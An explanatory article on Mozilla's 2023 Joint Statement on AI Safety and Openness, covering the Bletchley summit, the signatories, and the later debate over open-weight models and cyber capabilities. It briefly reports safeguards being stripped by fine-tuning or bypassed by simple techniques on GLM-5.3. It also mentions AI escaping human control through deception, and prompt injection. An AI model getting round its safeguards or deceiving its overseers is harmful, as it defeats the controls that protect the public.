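# Mozilla's 2023 Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness

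## What did the statement say, and why was it published then?

The Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness is an open letter published on 31 October 2023 by Mozilla, the non-profit foundation and software company behind the Firefox web browser. In fewer than 400 words, it claims that AI becomes safer when more people can access it, study it and build on it. Mozilla organised the letter with Columbia University, and more than 1,800 people signed it, according to Mozilla's *Charging ahead on AI openness and safety* (2024). The occasion was the first AI Safety Summit, which the British government opened at Bletchley Park on 1 November. Governments had started to talk seriously about restricting powerful AI models, and the signatories worried that open models would be restricted first.

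### Weights, and what it means to open them

An AI model like the one behind ChatGPT is a very long list of numbers called weights. To train the model, the developer feeds it enormous amounts of text while a program repeatedly adjusts the weights to improve its outputs. When somebody types in a question, the computer uses the weights to calculate an answer. Anyone with the file of weights and enough computing power can therefore run the model on their own machines without anyone monitoring them. They can also fine-tune it, which means training it a little further to change its behaviour. A hospital might fine-tune a general model to summarise patient notes, while somebody else might fine-tune the same model so that it stops refusing harmful requests.

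The developer of a closed model keeps the weights private, so outsiders can use the model only through a website, an app or an API (an interface that lets other software send it questions). With an open-weight model, anyone can download the weights. For open source AI in the strict sense, the developer also releases the code and enough information about the training data for other people to study, change and share the system. Many people, including several in this story, say "open source" when they mean open-weight. The US telecommunications agency NTIA wrote in *Dual Use Foundation Artificial Intelligence Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024) that "openness" has no agreed definition and is a matter of degree.

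A week before the summit, the British government's *Frontier AI capabilities and risks* discussed the risks and benefits of releasing a model's weights openly. An open release is permanent, and other people can copy the model and fine-tune it. Removing its safety features was already relatively cheap, but the freedom to modify models is also essential for innovation and for wider research into AI safety. A developer who offers only an API can monitor how people use the model and shut off access, though some of the model's abilities can still leak out. Researchers had trained Alpaca, an openly released model, on answers from OpenAI's closed GPT-3.5, and Alpaca did not have the same safety features. The paper added that an API could make misuse easier, because it may take less skill to use than a downloaded model.

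### The dispute in the autumn of 2023

Much of the worry about open models came from proposals to license AI. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, had asked Congress for a new agency that "licenses any effort above a certain scale of capabilities", as quoted in Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer but it contains the answers*. On 8 September, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley announced a framework for AI legislation with a licensing regime among its main goals, according to Inside Privacy's *Senators Release Bipartisan Framework for AI Legislation* (2023). The Future of Life Institute, which had earlier called for a six-month pause on training the largest models, and the youth group Encode Justice supported a similar scheme in *AI Licensing for a Better Future*. They thought licensing could address documented current harms as well as possible catastrophes.

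Under a scheme like this, only licensed companies could build the most advanced models. In *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks* (2023), Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan described the reasoning as non-proliferation, the approach governments take to nuclear weapons. The idea is that a government can contain a dangerous technology if few people can build it. They thought licensing would only benefit the companies already in the lead. Non-proliferation also fits badly with open release, since a developer who posts weights online can no longer contain them.

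People were also already arguing about open release. In September, Elizabeth Seger and colleagues had suggested that the risks of open-sourcing some highly capable future models might outweigh the benefits. Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, spent the last days of October on social media attacking the push for restrictions.

The summit's subject was "frontier" AI. In *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), 28 countries and the European Union used the word for highly capable general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced ones of the day, along with some narrower systems that could cause similar harm. They were especially concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology and warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm". The declaration contains nothing about open models. Civil society groups who attended the summit disliked the focus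 on frontier AI and, in the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Post-Summit civil society communique* (2023), asked governments to put regulation of well-established harms first.

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October, the day before the statement came out. The order (Federal Register, 2023) has a separate section on "dual-use foundation models" with widely available weights. A foundation model is a large model that learns from broad data and that others can adapt to many uses. To count as "dual-use", a model had to have at least tens of billions of parameters and be good at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, health or the economy, or be easy to modify to become good at them. The order's examples were helping non-experts make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, enabling powerful cyberattacks, and escaping human control through deception. Adding safeguards did not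 take a model out of the category.

Biden did not restrict open weights. The order acknowledged both "substantial benefits to innovation" and "substantial security risks, such as the removal of safeguards", and it gave the Secretary of Commerce 270 days to consult the public and report back. The consultation had to cover three things:

- the risks when people fine-tune open models or strip out their safeguards
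- the benefits for innovation and research, including research into AI safety
- the voluntary, regulatory and international mechanisms that could manage both

The department recommended in July 2024 that the government monitor open models rather than restrict them. The order also required companies developing the largest models, including closed ones, to tell the government who owned and held the weights and how they protected them. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025 (Federal Register, 2025).

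### What the summit made of open models

The signatories published the statement before the discussions at Bletchley began, so they were arguing against what they expected participants to say. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023) records what participants did discuss, in summaries from the chairs of the first day's eight roundtables. The government published these summaries as host of the summit, not as its own policy.

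The roundtable on unpredictable advances, chaired by Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, expressed the clearest worry about open models. It granted that open access helps transparency and research. But nobody can withdraw an open model with dangerous capabilities after its release, which the group thought deserved "particular concern" because of possible misuse. It still asked for an open discussion of the risks and benefits. The roundtable on international cooperation noted that open-source models can spread quickly between countries. The scientists' roundtable wanted people to discuss open and closed release "but not too heatedly", and added that model size matters.

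The brief for the roundtable on national policy included licensing and approaches to open-source models, but the published summary has no conclusion on either. Marietje Schaake of Stanford, who chaired the roundtable on AI's effects on society, had signed Mozilla's statement, so the two camps overlapped somewhat.

On 2 November the UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) recorded "a debate about open-source models", which might pose particular risks but might also promote innovation and transparency, including in safety techniques. Some participants also suggested that developers of AI models in general should, in certain circumstances, have to prove a model safe before deploying it, but the summit settled neither issue.

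### The text, from top to bottom

Mozilla's *Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness* opens by calling for "openness, transparency, and broad access" to be a global priority. The signatories wrote that AI governance was at a critical juncture and that reducing current and future harms required embracing all three.

The signatories conceded that openly available models carry risks, because malicious people can abuse them and ill-equipped developers can deploy them. But they said the same is true of proprietary technologies, and that public access and scrutiny have made technology safer "time and time again".

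In the next sentence, the sharpest in the text, the signatories rejected the idea that tight, proprietary control of foundation models is "the only path" to protecting people from society-scale harm, calling it "naive at best, dangerous at worst". Because of the word "only", someone could agree with that sentence and still believe that a few models should stay closed.

In the third paragraph, the signatories warned that rushing into the wrong kind of regulation can concentrate power and so hurt competition and innovation. They did not oppose regulation as such, and they did not specify the wrong kind or use the word "licensing". They also thought that open models could improve policymaking by letting more people take part in the debate with some knowledge of the technology.

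The signatories then acknowledged that people disagreed about what "open" means for AI. They called this debate important but did not want to wait for it to finish. They wanted more experiments with openness in "a race to AI safety".

What did they want in practice? They asked for investment in a "spectrum of approaches", from open source to open science, with three aims:

1. Independent research, collaboration and shared knowledge, so that people understand the capabilities, risks and harms of AI sooner.
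2. More public scrutiny and accountability, by helping regulators adopt tools to monitor large AI systems.
3. Lower barriers to entry for newcomers who want to build responsible AI.

Publishing weights is one way to pursue the first and third aims, but the second depends on what regulators can see and measure, and they might get access without the public getting it too.

The signatories ended by describing themselves as a diverse group whose views sometimes differed, including on how developers should manage and release open source AI. They agreed that open, responsible and transparent approaches would be critical to safety. The last line, which is the one people quote, calls openness "an antidote, not a poison" for AI safety and security.

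### What is missing from the text

The statement does not define "open". The signatories wrote of "openly available models", "open models", "open source" and "open science" without distinguishing between them, and the word "weights" does not appear. A reader could take the statement as a defence of downloadable weights, a call for companies to publish more about how their models work, or both.

The statement also sets no capability threshold. It treats a small research model the same as the most powerful system anyone might build, whereas Biden's order, a day earlier, had drawn a rough line based on a model's size and what it could do. The statement gives no rule for when a developer should release weights, what testing should come first, or who should decide. The signatories disagreed about how to release open source AI, so they may not have been able to agree on such a rule.

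The statement gives no example, study or link to support its two main empirical claims, which it introduces with "time and time again" and "history shows us."

### How the organisers read it

A week later, on 7 November, the first two people listed as signatories, Mark Surman (president of the Mozilla Foundation) and Camille François (Columbia University), published their own account in Mozilla's *A Third Way on AI* (2023). They complained that the news around the summit had offered a choice between unbridled optimism and existential fear. Their third way combined well-designed regulation, open markets and open source.

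The post makes the statement's targets much clearer. Surman and François liked Biden's order but were less happy with Bletchley, where they saw too much faith in companies regulating themselves and "nods" towards licensing. They quoted Kapoor and Narayanan's warning that licensing would increase concentration and might worsen the risks. They also described a "major threat" to open source AI from people who used the fear of existential risk to propose rules that would shut it down.

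They also gave some of the missing examples. They wrote that open source had let Linux and Firefox compete in the early days of the web, and that it had already helped catch critical bugs in the tools AI developers use. But their claims were more cautious than the statement's last line, since they added that open source was not "a panacea" and that companies could twist it to gather even more power. In their summary of the statement, openness in software and science was "neither a silver bullet nor a danger".

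They pointed to the US consultation on open weights as an example of what they hoped to achieve. They described its subject as "in essence, open-source foundation models", again using "open-source" loosely. They wrote that the goal of the statement was exactly this kind of process, one that weighed risks against benefits and arrived at a nuanced policy.

In *AI Insight Forum*, a written submission to the US Senate dated 8 November, Surman (2023) discussed policy in more detail than the statement did. He told the senators that regulation is needed and that open source developers should not be exempt from it. He gave a restrictive licensing regime as an example of a bad rule, because it would make a few dominant companies the gatekeepers of AI. He called openness a spectrum and said that open and closed models can coexist. He also drew a distinction that the statement lacks, between banning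 open source over hypothetical harms and holding every project, open or closed, to "minimum criteria of responsible release", which he did not list.

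## Who signed it, and how was it received?

Wodecki (2023), in *5 Takeaways from the UK's AI Safety Summit*, put the number of signatories at about 150 on 2 November, two days after publication. By 7 November, Surman and François counted more than 1,500 besides themselves. Mozilla's page for the statement now gives a total of 1,821 and names 82, nearly all with an affiliation. Those 82 are mostly founders, professors and directors, and the other 1,739 may have quite different backgrounds. The affiliations show only where signatories worked, so the signatures of two people from Meta don't mean that the company signed.

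### The 82 names

Eight of the 82 signatories gave Mozilla, its investment fund or a Mozilla fellowship as their affiliation. Mozilla was partly defending its own new line of work. In March 2023, *Mozilla wants to do for A.I. what it did for web browsers* (Surman and Draief, 2023) had announced a community to build open-source AI tools independently of the tech giants. Moez Draief also signed the statement.

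Several of the best-known signatories study the harm that AI already does. Deborah Raji of UC Berkeley, Joy Buolamwini of the Algorithmic Justice League, the Mozilla fellow Abeba Birhane and Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute are known for work on discrimination and corporate power. None of them was selling AI models, but they stood to gain access to them, because outsiders can't properly check a system for bias if the company that built it decides who can examine it.

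The developers of open models had the most to lose from a licensing law. Arthur Mensch and two others of Mistral, a French start-up, signed the statement, as did LeCun and Joelle Pineau of Meta, which gives away its Llama models. Julien Chaumond and Yacine Jernite of Hugging Face, which hosts other people's models, also signed. So did Stella Biderman and Aviya Skowron of EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, so not all the developers had a commercial interest.

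Investors also signed, including Anjney Midha of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and Andrew Ng of AI Fund. People who fund start-ups benefit when those companies can download a good model instead of training one or renting one from a competitor.

Signatories also came from open source and civil-liberties organisations: Stefano Maffulli of the Open Source Initiative, Brian Behlendorf of the Linux Foundation, Jimmy Wales of the Wikimedia Foundation, Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation and Brett Solomon of Access Now. For them, a rule against publishing weights could set a precedent well beyond AI, because a government would be forbidding people to publish a file based on what someone else might do with it.

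Two serving ministers signed, Jean-Noël Barrot of France and Audrey Tang of Taiwan, both responsible for digital affairs. Seven of the 82 signatories gave French affiliations: Barrot, the three from Mistral, Bruno Sportisse of the computer science institute INRIA, Anne Bouverot of the École Normale Supérieure and Frédérick Douzet of Université Paris 8. Cédric O, one of the three from Mistral, had been France's digital minister until 2022. Bouverot later became President Macron's special envoy for the February 2025 AI summit in Paris.

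France had an industrial reason to like openness. At Bletchley, its economy minister, Bruno Le Maire, said that "just one country with all of the technologies" would be a failure for everyone, as the New Straits Times (2023) reported. He meant the United States, whose companies the French company Mistral was trying to catch up with using open models.

Nobody among the 82 gave OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic as an affiliation.

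### How they could sign the same text

Some of the signatories were unlikely allies. Maria Ressa, the Filipino journalist and Nobel Peace Prize laureate who has spent years criticising Facebook for spreading disinformation, signed alongside two of Meta's AI leaders. Irina Rish and Blake Richards of Mila, the Quebec institute that Yoshua Bengio founded, signed in the same week that Bengio was warning reporters about open models. Surman and François welcomed the mix, writing that many of the signatories came "from surprising places" and were ready to work with people they usually disagree with.

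The statement leaves "open" undefined, so Raji could sign for the sake of outside scrutiny and Mensch for the sake of downloadable models. Both disliked leaving AI to a few companies. Signatories didn't have to agree on how dangerous AI is. LeCun signed even though he thought the doomsday scenarios were "preposterous" and the statement talks about protecting people from "society-scale harm".

The agreement didn't turn the signatories into a lasting bloc, either. In June 2026 a UN official mentioned that Ressa and Bengio had just been in New York together to discuss the first report of the UN's scientific panel on AI, according to the transcript of the UN's *Open Source for AI and Emerging Technologies*.

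### LeCun's accusation

The statement came out during a public row. On Sunday 29 October, LeCun wrote on X that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic were "the ones doing massive corporate lobbying at the moment", as Futurism quoted him. He accused them of attempting regulatory capture, in which companies shape their industry's rules to protect themselves from competitors. He wrote that if their "fearmongering campaigns" succeeded, "a small number of companies will control AI".

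LeCun was also arguing with old friends Geoffrey Hinton and Bengio, with whom he had shared the Turing Award, the most prestigious prize in computer science, for their work on deep learning. According to The Decoder's *Meta-AI chief Yann LeCun fears bleak AI future*, he told Hinton, Bengio and the computer scientist Stuart Russell that their warnings gave ammunition to the corporate lobbyists. The Decoder listed Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, among the lobbyists instead of Amodei. LeCun supported rules for AI products but objected to rules for research and development.

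Hassabis answered LeCun on 31 October, the day Mozilla published the statement. "I pretty much disagree with most of those comments from Yann," he told CNBC, in an interview reported in NBC Chicago's *Google DeepMind boss hits back at Meta AI chief over 'fearmongering' claim*. He denied that DeepMind was seeking regulatory capture and named three kinds of risk: near-term harms such as deepfakes and bias, misuse by bad actors, and the long-term problem of keeping very capable AI under control. Open models fall under misuse, which he called a question about "proliferation of these systems and access to these systems". He wanted to discuss regulation early rather than "on the eve of some of these dangerous things happening".

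Hinton replied on X that he had left Google so he could speak freely about the existential threat, which doesn't fit the theory that big tech companies invented the threat for profit.

The closed labs clearly wanted regulation, since Altman had publicly asked Congress for licensing. It's much harder to show that they wanted it in order to shut out rivals. But a rule can favour large companies even if they proposed it in good faith. In July 2026, after Hassabis, Altman and Amodei had all published proposals for regulation, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) pointed out that their companies already had the lawyers, security teams and government contacts to get through a complicated certification process. Start-ups and open-source developers would find it much harder.

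The same suspicion applies to supporters of open AI. The Decoder suggested that Meta might want Llama to become something like Android, Google's phone operating system, so that Meta could earn money from related services and benefit from the developers who build on it. In December 2023, Meta and IBM launched the AI Alliance, a coalition for open AI. Fortune (2023) asked whether such efforts might also help incumbents, although the alliance's founding members included CERN, the Linux Foundation and more than a dozen academic institutions.

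Signatories have kept making the argument from motive. Raffi Krikorian signed in 2023 and is now Mozilla's chief technology officer. In *Is Open-Source AI Really the Dangerous Path?*, Krikorian (2026) observed that the loudest safety arguments arrived about when models became cheap enough to shift the real competition to the software around them. He added that this isn't evidence of a conspiracy. The timing is also weak evidence about incentives, because he dates the start of the battle to Amodei's warning to Congress about advanced open-source AI, three years earlier. Amodei was making the usual point that nobody can recall published weights, and whether that is true doesn't depend on what Anthropic earns from it.

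### What people said at the summit

Bengio, whom the British government had just chosen to lead a report on the state of the science, made the clearest case against open release that week. He told Reuters that the risks of open-source AI were a high priority because bad actors could get hold of a model and modify it (Coulter and Sandle, 2023, *AI summit a start but global agreement a distant hope*). "You can't have the open-source release of these powerful systems", he said, and still protect the public with the right guardrails. He was talking about powerful systems rather than every open model, so he could have accepted much of what the signatories wanted. Much of the disagreement was about which systems counted as powerful.

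Elon Musk expressed mixed views on open-source AI in his conversation with Rishi Sunak, the British prime minister. He said that it would start to approach or exceed human-level intelligence and that "I don't know quite what to do about it". But he also admitted to "a slight bias towards open source", because "at least you can see what's going on", as quoted in IoT World Today's *Elon Musk Calls AI Force for Good at AI Safety Summit*. He thought open models lagged closed ones by six to twelve months and that this "might be actually an okay situation". He also wondered whether you really can see what's going on with AI. That is a reasonable worry about the statement's case for transparency, because people can't read a file of weights line by line as they can open source code.

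Two Chinese participants in the UK's AI Safety Summit disagreed about open-source AI. Yi Zeng, who had chaired the roundtable most worried about open models, said his generation of computer scientists had benefited enormously from the open operating systems Linux and BSD, but he wasn't sure that approach could continue with large AI models. Wu Zhaohui, China's vice-minister of science and technology, wanted AI technologies available to the public "under open-source terms". ITPro's *The UK's hollow AI Safety Summit has only emphasized global divides* quoted both men and judged that the summit had sidelined open source.

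POLITICO described two camps in *OPEN SEASON* (2023). OpenAI, Anthropic and people worried about existential risk leaned towards closed models, while EleutherAI, Stability AI and Meta favoured open ones. This division roughly fits the companies but fits other people less well. The computer scientist Wendy Hall compared the arguments for open source to "saying anyone can have a gun", but in the same conversation said that a ban would give the big companies all the power. She had heard "no real consensus" in her roundtables. Peter Cihon, a policy manager at the software-sharing site GitHub, wanted immediate regulation based on how risky a use was, not on whether the model was open. He also asked how much an open release adds to existing risk, which is now the usual way to frame the problem.

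Oliver Dowden, the deputy prime minister, told POLITICO that there was "a very high bar to restrict open source in any way". He supported open source in general because he could see it turning tiny start-ups into billion-dollar companies within months, though Wodecki described him as a high-profile backer of the signatories.

Casey Newton, who writes the technology newsletter Platformer, was less impressed by the talk of regulatory capture. After Biden's executive order, he had written that the government was regulating the industry gently and on its own terms, and many people in the industry and academia told him he was wrong. In Platformer's *The case for a little AI regulation*, he explained their view with an analogy he admitted was glib. If the hammer had just been invented, the government could require a licence to buy one, or it could let anyone buy one, outlaw assault and fund police.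 Under the second policy, people would build more, and most would not use their hammers to hurt anyone.

Newton argued that not every safety rule is regulatory capture. The order only required developers to report very large models to the government, though critics called its threshold for such models an arbitrary limit on the next generation of AI. Newton also noted that Meta signed the same non-binding agreement as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic at the end of the summit, so both camps agreed to let governments test their models before release.

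### Responses to the statement itself

Few people published critiques of the statement itself. Bengio, Hall and Yi discussed open models in general, and most journalists who mentioned the statement used it to illustrate the wider debate. Some later criticism was about Meta and IBM rather than the statement. For example, Scientific American's *An Alliance Calling For More Open AI Should Heed Their Own Call* attacked the two companies' claim to the moral high ground, citing job cuts and a lawsuit over the treatment of Kenyan content moderators.

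In *Decoding the Debate*, Amighetti compared the statement with a paper by Seger and colleagues on the risks of open-sourcing highly capable models. That paper proposed risk assessments, more government oversight and gradual release. Amighetti noted that the statement has nothing comparable apart from investing in "a spectrum of approaches". This is a fair complaint, and probably the most important one, since a government that agreed with every sentence in the statement still wouldn't know what to do about a particular model.

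Amighetti sided with Mozilla anyway. He thought its position was "more concrete" and had a solid track record behind it, which is somewhat hard to reconcile with his own complaint. He also read the statement as a call for immediate, full and free access to advanced models for everyone, which the signatories never asked for. He wrote that he would reconsider if there were compelling evidence of open models that safety mechanisms failed to contain, or if governments failed to agree on standards.

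### LeCun after Meta

LeCun's view hardly changed when he left Meta in 2025. While he was reportedly preparing to leave, Anthropic described a large cyberattack that AI had carried out with almost no human oversight, and Senator Chris Murphy called for tougher regulation. LeCun replied that companies like Anthropic were using questionable studies to frighten people into accepting rules that would hurt open models, according to The Decoder's *LeCun accuses Anthropic of exploiting AI cyberattack fears for regulatory capture*.

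In June 2026 LeCun defended access to two of Anthropic's closed models, Fable and Mythos 5, which the US government had blocked foreigners from using. TechCentral.ie's *LeCun blasts Fable and Mythos bans* (2026) reported that he compared this to banning the printing press. "Safety yes, blocking the spread of knowledge no," he said. By then he was objecting to limits on who may use AI, as well as limits on open weights.

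He made the full argument a few days later, on 23 June, in a keynote at the United Nations' Open Source Week. People increasingly get their information through AI assistants, he said, and every assistant is biased in some way. He argued that if a handful of companies on the American West Coast and in China make all of them, that is dangerous for democracy and for cultural and linguistic diversity. He said we need many different assistants for the same reason we need many newspapers, and that most countries can't afford to build a leading model alone.

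LeCun's solution is Project Tapestry, which he started with colleagues at the AI Alliance. Each participant trains a shared model on its own data and its own computers. The participants then exchange only the model's weights, so nobody has to hand over data. Anyone could fine-tune the finished model for their own country or business. LeCun said he had tried to get Meta's leadership to play an important role in it, "but that didn't quite fly". That makes it harder to dismiss him as Meta's spokesman. He still has a commercial interest, since his new company, AMI Labs, raised $1 billion for what Oreskovic (2026) called a "bet against LLMs", the large language models behind today's chatbots.

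In a keynote to the UN, LeCun said that people had "very widely overstated" the danger of cyberattacks and bioweapons, and that restricting access for security reasons was "medieval obscurantism". He acknowledged that some of his friends disagree. Belshaw, who posted a transcript, went further in *On the importance of Open Source AI* (2026), suggesting that the exaggerated fears were probably meant to produce regulation that destroys open source alternatives. LeCun didn't repeat that accusation in the keynote.

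He didn't offer evidence about cyberattacks or bioweapons either, so his case on those risks rests mostly on the comparison with the printing press. That comparison works fairly well for a model that answers questions, but less well for one that can carry out an attack, because a book can't break into a computer network.

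## Does public access to AI models make them safer?

The signatories never set out their argument in steps, but it goes roughly like this:

1. People abuse closed technology too.
2. When the public can examine a technology, people find its faults and fix them.
3. It is dangerous in itself for a few companies to control AI.
4. So openness is essential to AI safety.

The conclusion could mean that tight control by a few companies isn't the only way to protect people. It could also mean, more strongly, that openness makes AI less risky overall, which is how most people would understand the line about an antidote.

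The weak version of the claim, that closed control isn't the only thing that helps, requires very little support. It holds if people also misuse closed models and outsiders sometimes catch problems a company has missed.

The strong version of the claim, that public access makes AI models safer overall, requires an estimate of how much harm open models prevent and how much they make possible. None of the premises provides that comparison. Thieves steal locked cars too, but that is no reason to leave a car unlocked, and the misuse of closed models likewise doesn't show that open models are as safe.

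That estimate should include the danger of concentrated control, which is probably the hardest part to measure. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues pointed out in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) that the developer of a closed model decides alone how it may behave for everyone who uses it. They also worried that many applications depending on the same model could all fail together. Elizabeth Seger, who led the 2023 paper against open-sourcing some highly capable models, now works at the Tony Blair Institute. She thinks the best reason to have open models is that they keep power from concentrating in a few hands, according to Newsroom America's *Anthropic Warns Z.ai's GLM-5.3 Poses Cyberattack Risk* (2026).

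Open weights seem to reduce the leading companies' dominance of the market. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) includes figures from OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to many models. In August 2026, eight of the ten most used models on OpenRouter had open weights, and Chinese developers had built seven of those eight. OpenRouter's customers can easily switch to the cheapest model, so they probably use open models more than most people do.

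### Two kinds of safety

Thirty economists and other experts, including the Nobel laureate Claudia Goldin, signed Mozilla's *Statement from Economists on the Importance of Open Source AI*. They distinguished between making applications safe and preventing malicious people from misusing AI. They thought open source AI generally helps give developers and users what they need to make their own applications safe. On misuse, they acknowledged a "vigorous debate" about whether wider access creates new risks.

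The 2023 statement conflates making models reliable with preventing their misuse. A hospital that wants its model to stop inventing symptoms has a very different problem from a government that wants to stop criminals from hacking the hospital, and the same published weights can help both the hospital and the criminals.

The economists were also optimistic about misuse. They compared open source AI to encryption, which politicians once feared would help criminals communicate secretly, and said the harm had been small compared with the economic benefits of a secure internet. The comparison is only partly reassuring, because an AI model can do some of a criminal's work, which encryption can't.

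A hospital can run an open-weight model on its own computers without sending patient data to anyone. The model also stays the same until the hospital decides to change it, while a company can alter or retire a closed model that its customers depend on.

Public access helps researchers because they can look inside the model. In *Persona Vectors* (2025), Chen, Arditi and colleagues found patterns of activity in two open-weight models that correspond to traits such as flattery and making things up. They used these patterns to predict which training data would strengthen those traits. Some of the team worked at Anthropic, whose own models are closed, but anyone can repeat the experiments because they used public models.

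To reduce misuse, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues filtered text relevant to biological weapons out of the training data in *Deep Ignorance* (2025), so the models learned little of it. These models were far more resistant to later training on this material than models with ordinary safeguards, but they could still use dangerous information that someone gave them.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced models for the government, also relies on open weights. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) states that certain types of safety research, including some of the institute's own, require access to weights.

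None of this strictly requires public access. A company could let selected researchers study a closed model's weights, and Seger and colleagues recommended this kind of arrangement in 2023. But the company would then choose who examines its model. Kapoor and colleagues added that closed developers regularly retire their models, so other scientists can't reproduce earlier results, and that built-in safety filters interfere with some research, such as a study of toxic speech that needed a model to produce it.

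The fullest account of how openness could make AI safer comes from people close to the statement. In November 2024, Mozilla and Columbia brought more than 45 experts together in San Francisco to work on open tools for AI safety. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (François, Péran et al., 2025) reports the results and concludes that openness can improve safety through independent scrutiny, fixes that don't have to come from one company, and oversight by people from different cultures. One of its examples is that some standard measures of accuracy require the probabilities a model gives to its possible answers, which the interfaces of some closed models don't provide.

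They also acknowledged gaps. Developers had few safety tests for languages other than English or for models that handle images and sound. They had limited defences against prompt injection, where somebody hides instructions in a web page or document to hijack an AI system that reads it. While most closed models come with some safety filters, a developer who downloads an open model often has to find or build them. So the hospital gets more control over the safety of its application, but also has to do more of the safety work itself.

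This may be one reason open models reach products less often than closed ones. In a 2026 survey by Mozilla and the research firm SlashData, developers put open models into production 12 percentage points less often. Mozilla blamed a lack of tools rather than the models' abilities.

### Weights compared with open source software

The claim that public scrutiny makes technology safer rests mainly on open source software, and it's a good claim about software. Somebody finds a flaw in the code, a maintainer publishes a patch, and users install it. In November 2026, Richard Horne, the head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, said that the Linux kernel project alone had patched more than a thousand vulnerabilities the month before. He also said that AI was helping people find and fix flaws faster than ever (Martin, 2026, *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months,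 warns cyber chief*).

A developer can also fix a faulty AI model by training a better version, but users have to want it. People who run an insecure copy of Linux have a good reason to update, because they are usually the ones an attack would harm. If a model's fault is that it helps people hack, however, hackers will keep the faulty copy, and the developer can't take it back. The comparison with software therefore works well for the hospital, which wants its errors corrected, but poorly for misuse.

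People can also learn less from a model's weights than from a program's source code. To explain why a model behaves as it does, they often need to know what data it was trained on. For example, Kapoor and colleagues noted that researchers need the training data to check whether a model exaggerates the biases in that data, or whether the data included questions from a test, which would make the model's score meaningless.

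Hardly any developer publishes that much. When Mozilla examined 16 notable open releases in August 2026, none came with the data information that the strict definition of open source AI requires. Krikorian's introduction to the same report praises a Swiss public consortium that released its weights, data and training code, so fuller disclosure is possible. But outsiders can run and modify most of what people call open source AI in 2026 without knowing how the developer made it.

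Security tools may be a better comparison than Linux. Defenders use them to look for holes in their own networks, and attackers can use them to break in. François and colleagues quoted CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, on why most security experts still want to publish them. These experts think the benefits for defenders outweigh the harms, partly because attackers will often get the tools anyway. That last reason matters a lot for AI, and whether it holds depends on what attackers could get if nobody published the weights.

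### The case against open release

Seger and colleagues made the best-known early case for caution about open-sourcing in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023). They agreed that open-sourcing had done much more good than harm so far, for software and for most AI, but they worried that some future models might be capable enough to cause extreme harm. They also argued that developers could get many of the benefits in other ways, such as giving outside researchers controlled access. In 2023, nobody could test their forecast on the models they had in mind.

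The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, led by Yoshua Bengio, says that open-weight models have substantial benefits for research and for people with fewer resources. But it also warns that these models can't be recalled once released, that their safeguards are easier to remove, and that their use is harder to monitor. The British government had listed the same concerns before the Bletchley summit.

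In August 2026, the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.3 but initially withheld the weights and spent two weeks testing the model with vetted security partners, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Gabriel Wagner of the consultancy Concordia AI told Baptista and Chen that, as far as he knew, no Chinese lab had publicly justified such a delay on safety grounds before. Z.ai said it had added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and had trained the model to reject malicious tasks.

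Anthropic researchers Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that the model could build complete exploits, which are programs or techniques that use a flaw in software to break into it, by itself. In simulated tests, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, while the same techniques failed against Anthropic's safeguarded Claude models. Blanco (2026) reports in *GLM-5.3* that the model built exploits in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 successes for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. In April, Anthropic had given Mythos Preview only to selected defenders because of the risks it posed.

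Anthropic sells closed models, so it has an obvious interest in this conclusion, but others who tested GLM-5.3 also thought it was unusually strong. Fasano and colleagues cited an assessment by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which called it the most cyber-capable open-weight model. The security firm Irregular tested it on 13 multi-stage attack scenarios, and it completed three at least once. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reported that this was the best result Irregular had recorded for an openly available model, although GLM-5.3 still trailed the leading models.

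The Anthropic researchers also conceded that defenders can use GLM-5.3. They complained mainly about its safeguards, but even a more careful developer wouldn't entirely solve that problem in an open release, because people who hold a model's weights can remove its safeguards.

### How far behind are open models?

In July 2026, AISI estimated that the best open models were four to seven months behind closed ones in cyberattack skills, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. A shorter lag leaves the world less time to prepare for what open models can do.

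The range comes from two kinds of test. On 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program, GLM-5.2 (the predecessor of GLM-5.3) did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. AISI also built a simulated company network with about 20 machines, where an attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far in this network as a closed model from nearly seven months earlier. AISI trusted the network result less because it had fewer tests of that kind.

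Other estimates are similar. CAISI estimated that GLM-5.2's cyber skills as of June matched those of Claude Opus 4.6 from February. Epoch AI, a research group that combines many tests into one index, found an average gap of four months in general ability since January 2026. Mozilla calculated a gap of about 4.4 months from data on the length of tasks AI models can complete.

AISI warned that its estimate couldn't predict whether open models would match the big jump Mythos Preview had just made. If Anthropic's figures are right, GLM-5.3 came close to matching it within about five months.

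Both sides can cite these numbers. A short gap means dangerous abilities soon reach people whom nobody can monitor. It also means keeping a model closed only delays this, at least while somebody else is willing to publish a similar one. The delay can be valuable. While Mythos Preview was available only to selected defenders, they found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software, according to Fasano and colleagues.

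### Marginal risk, worked through for cyberattacks

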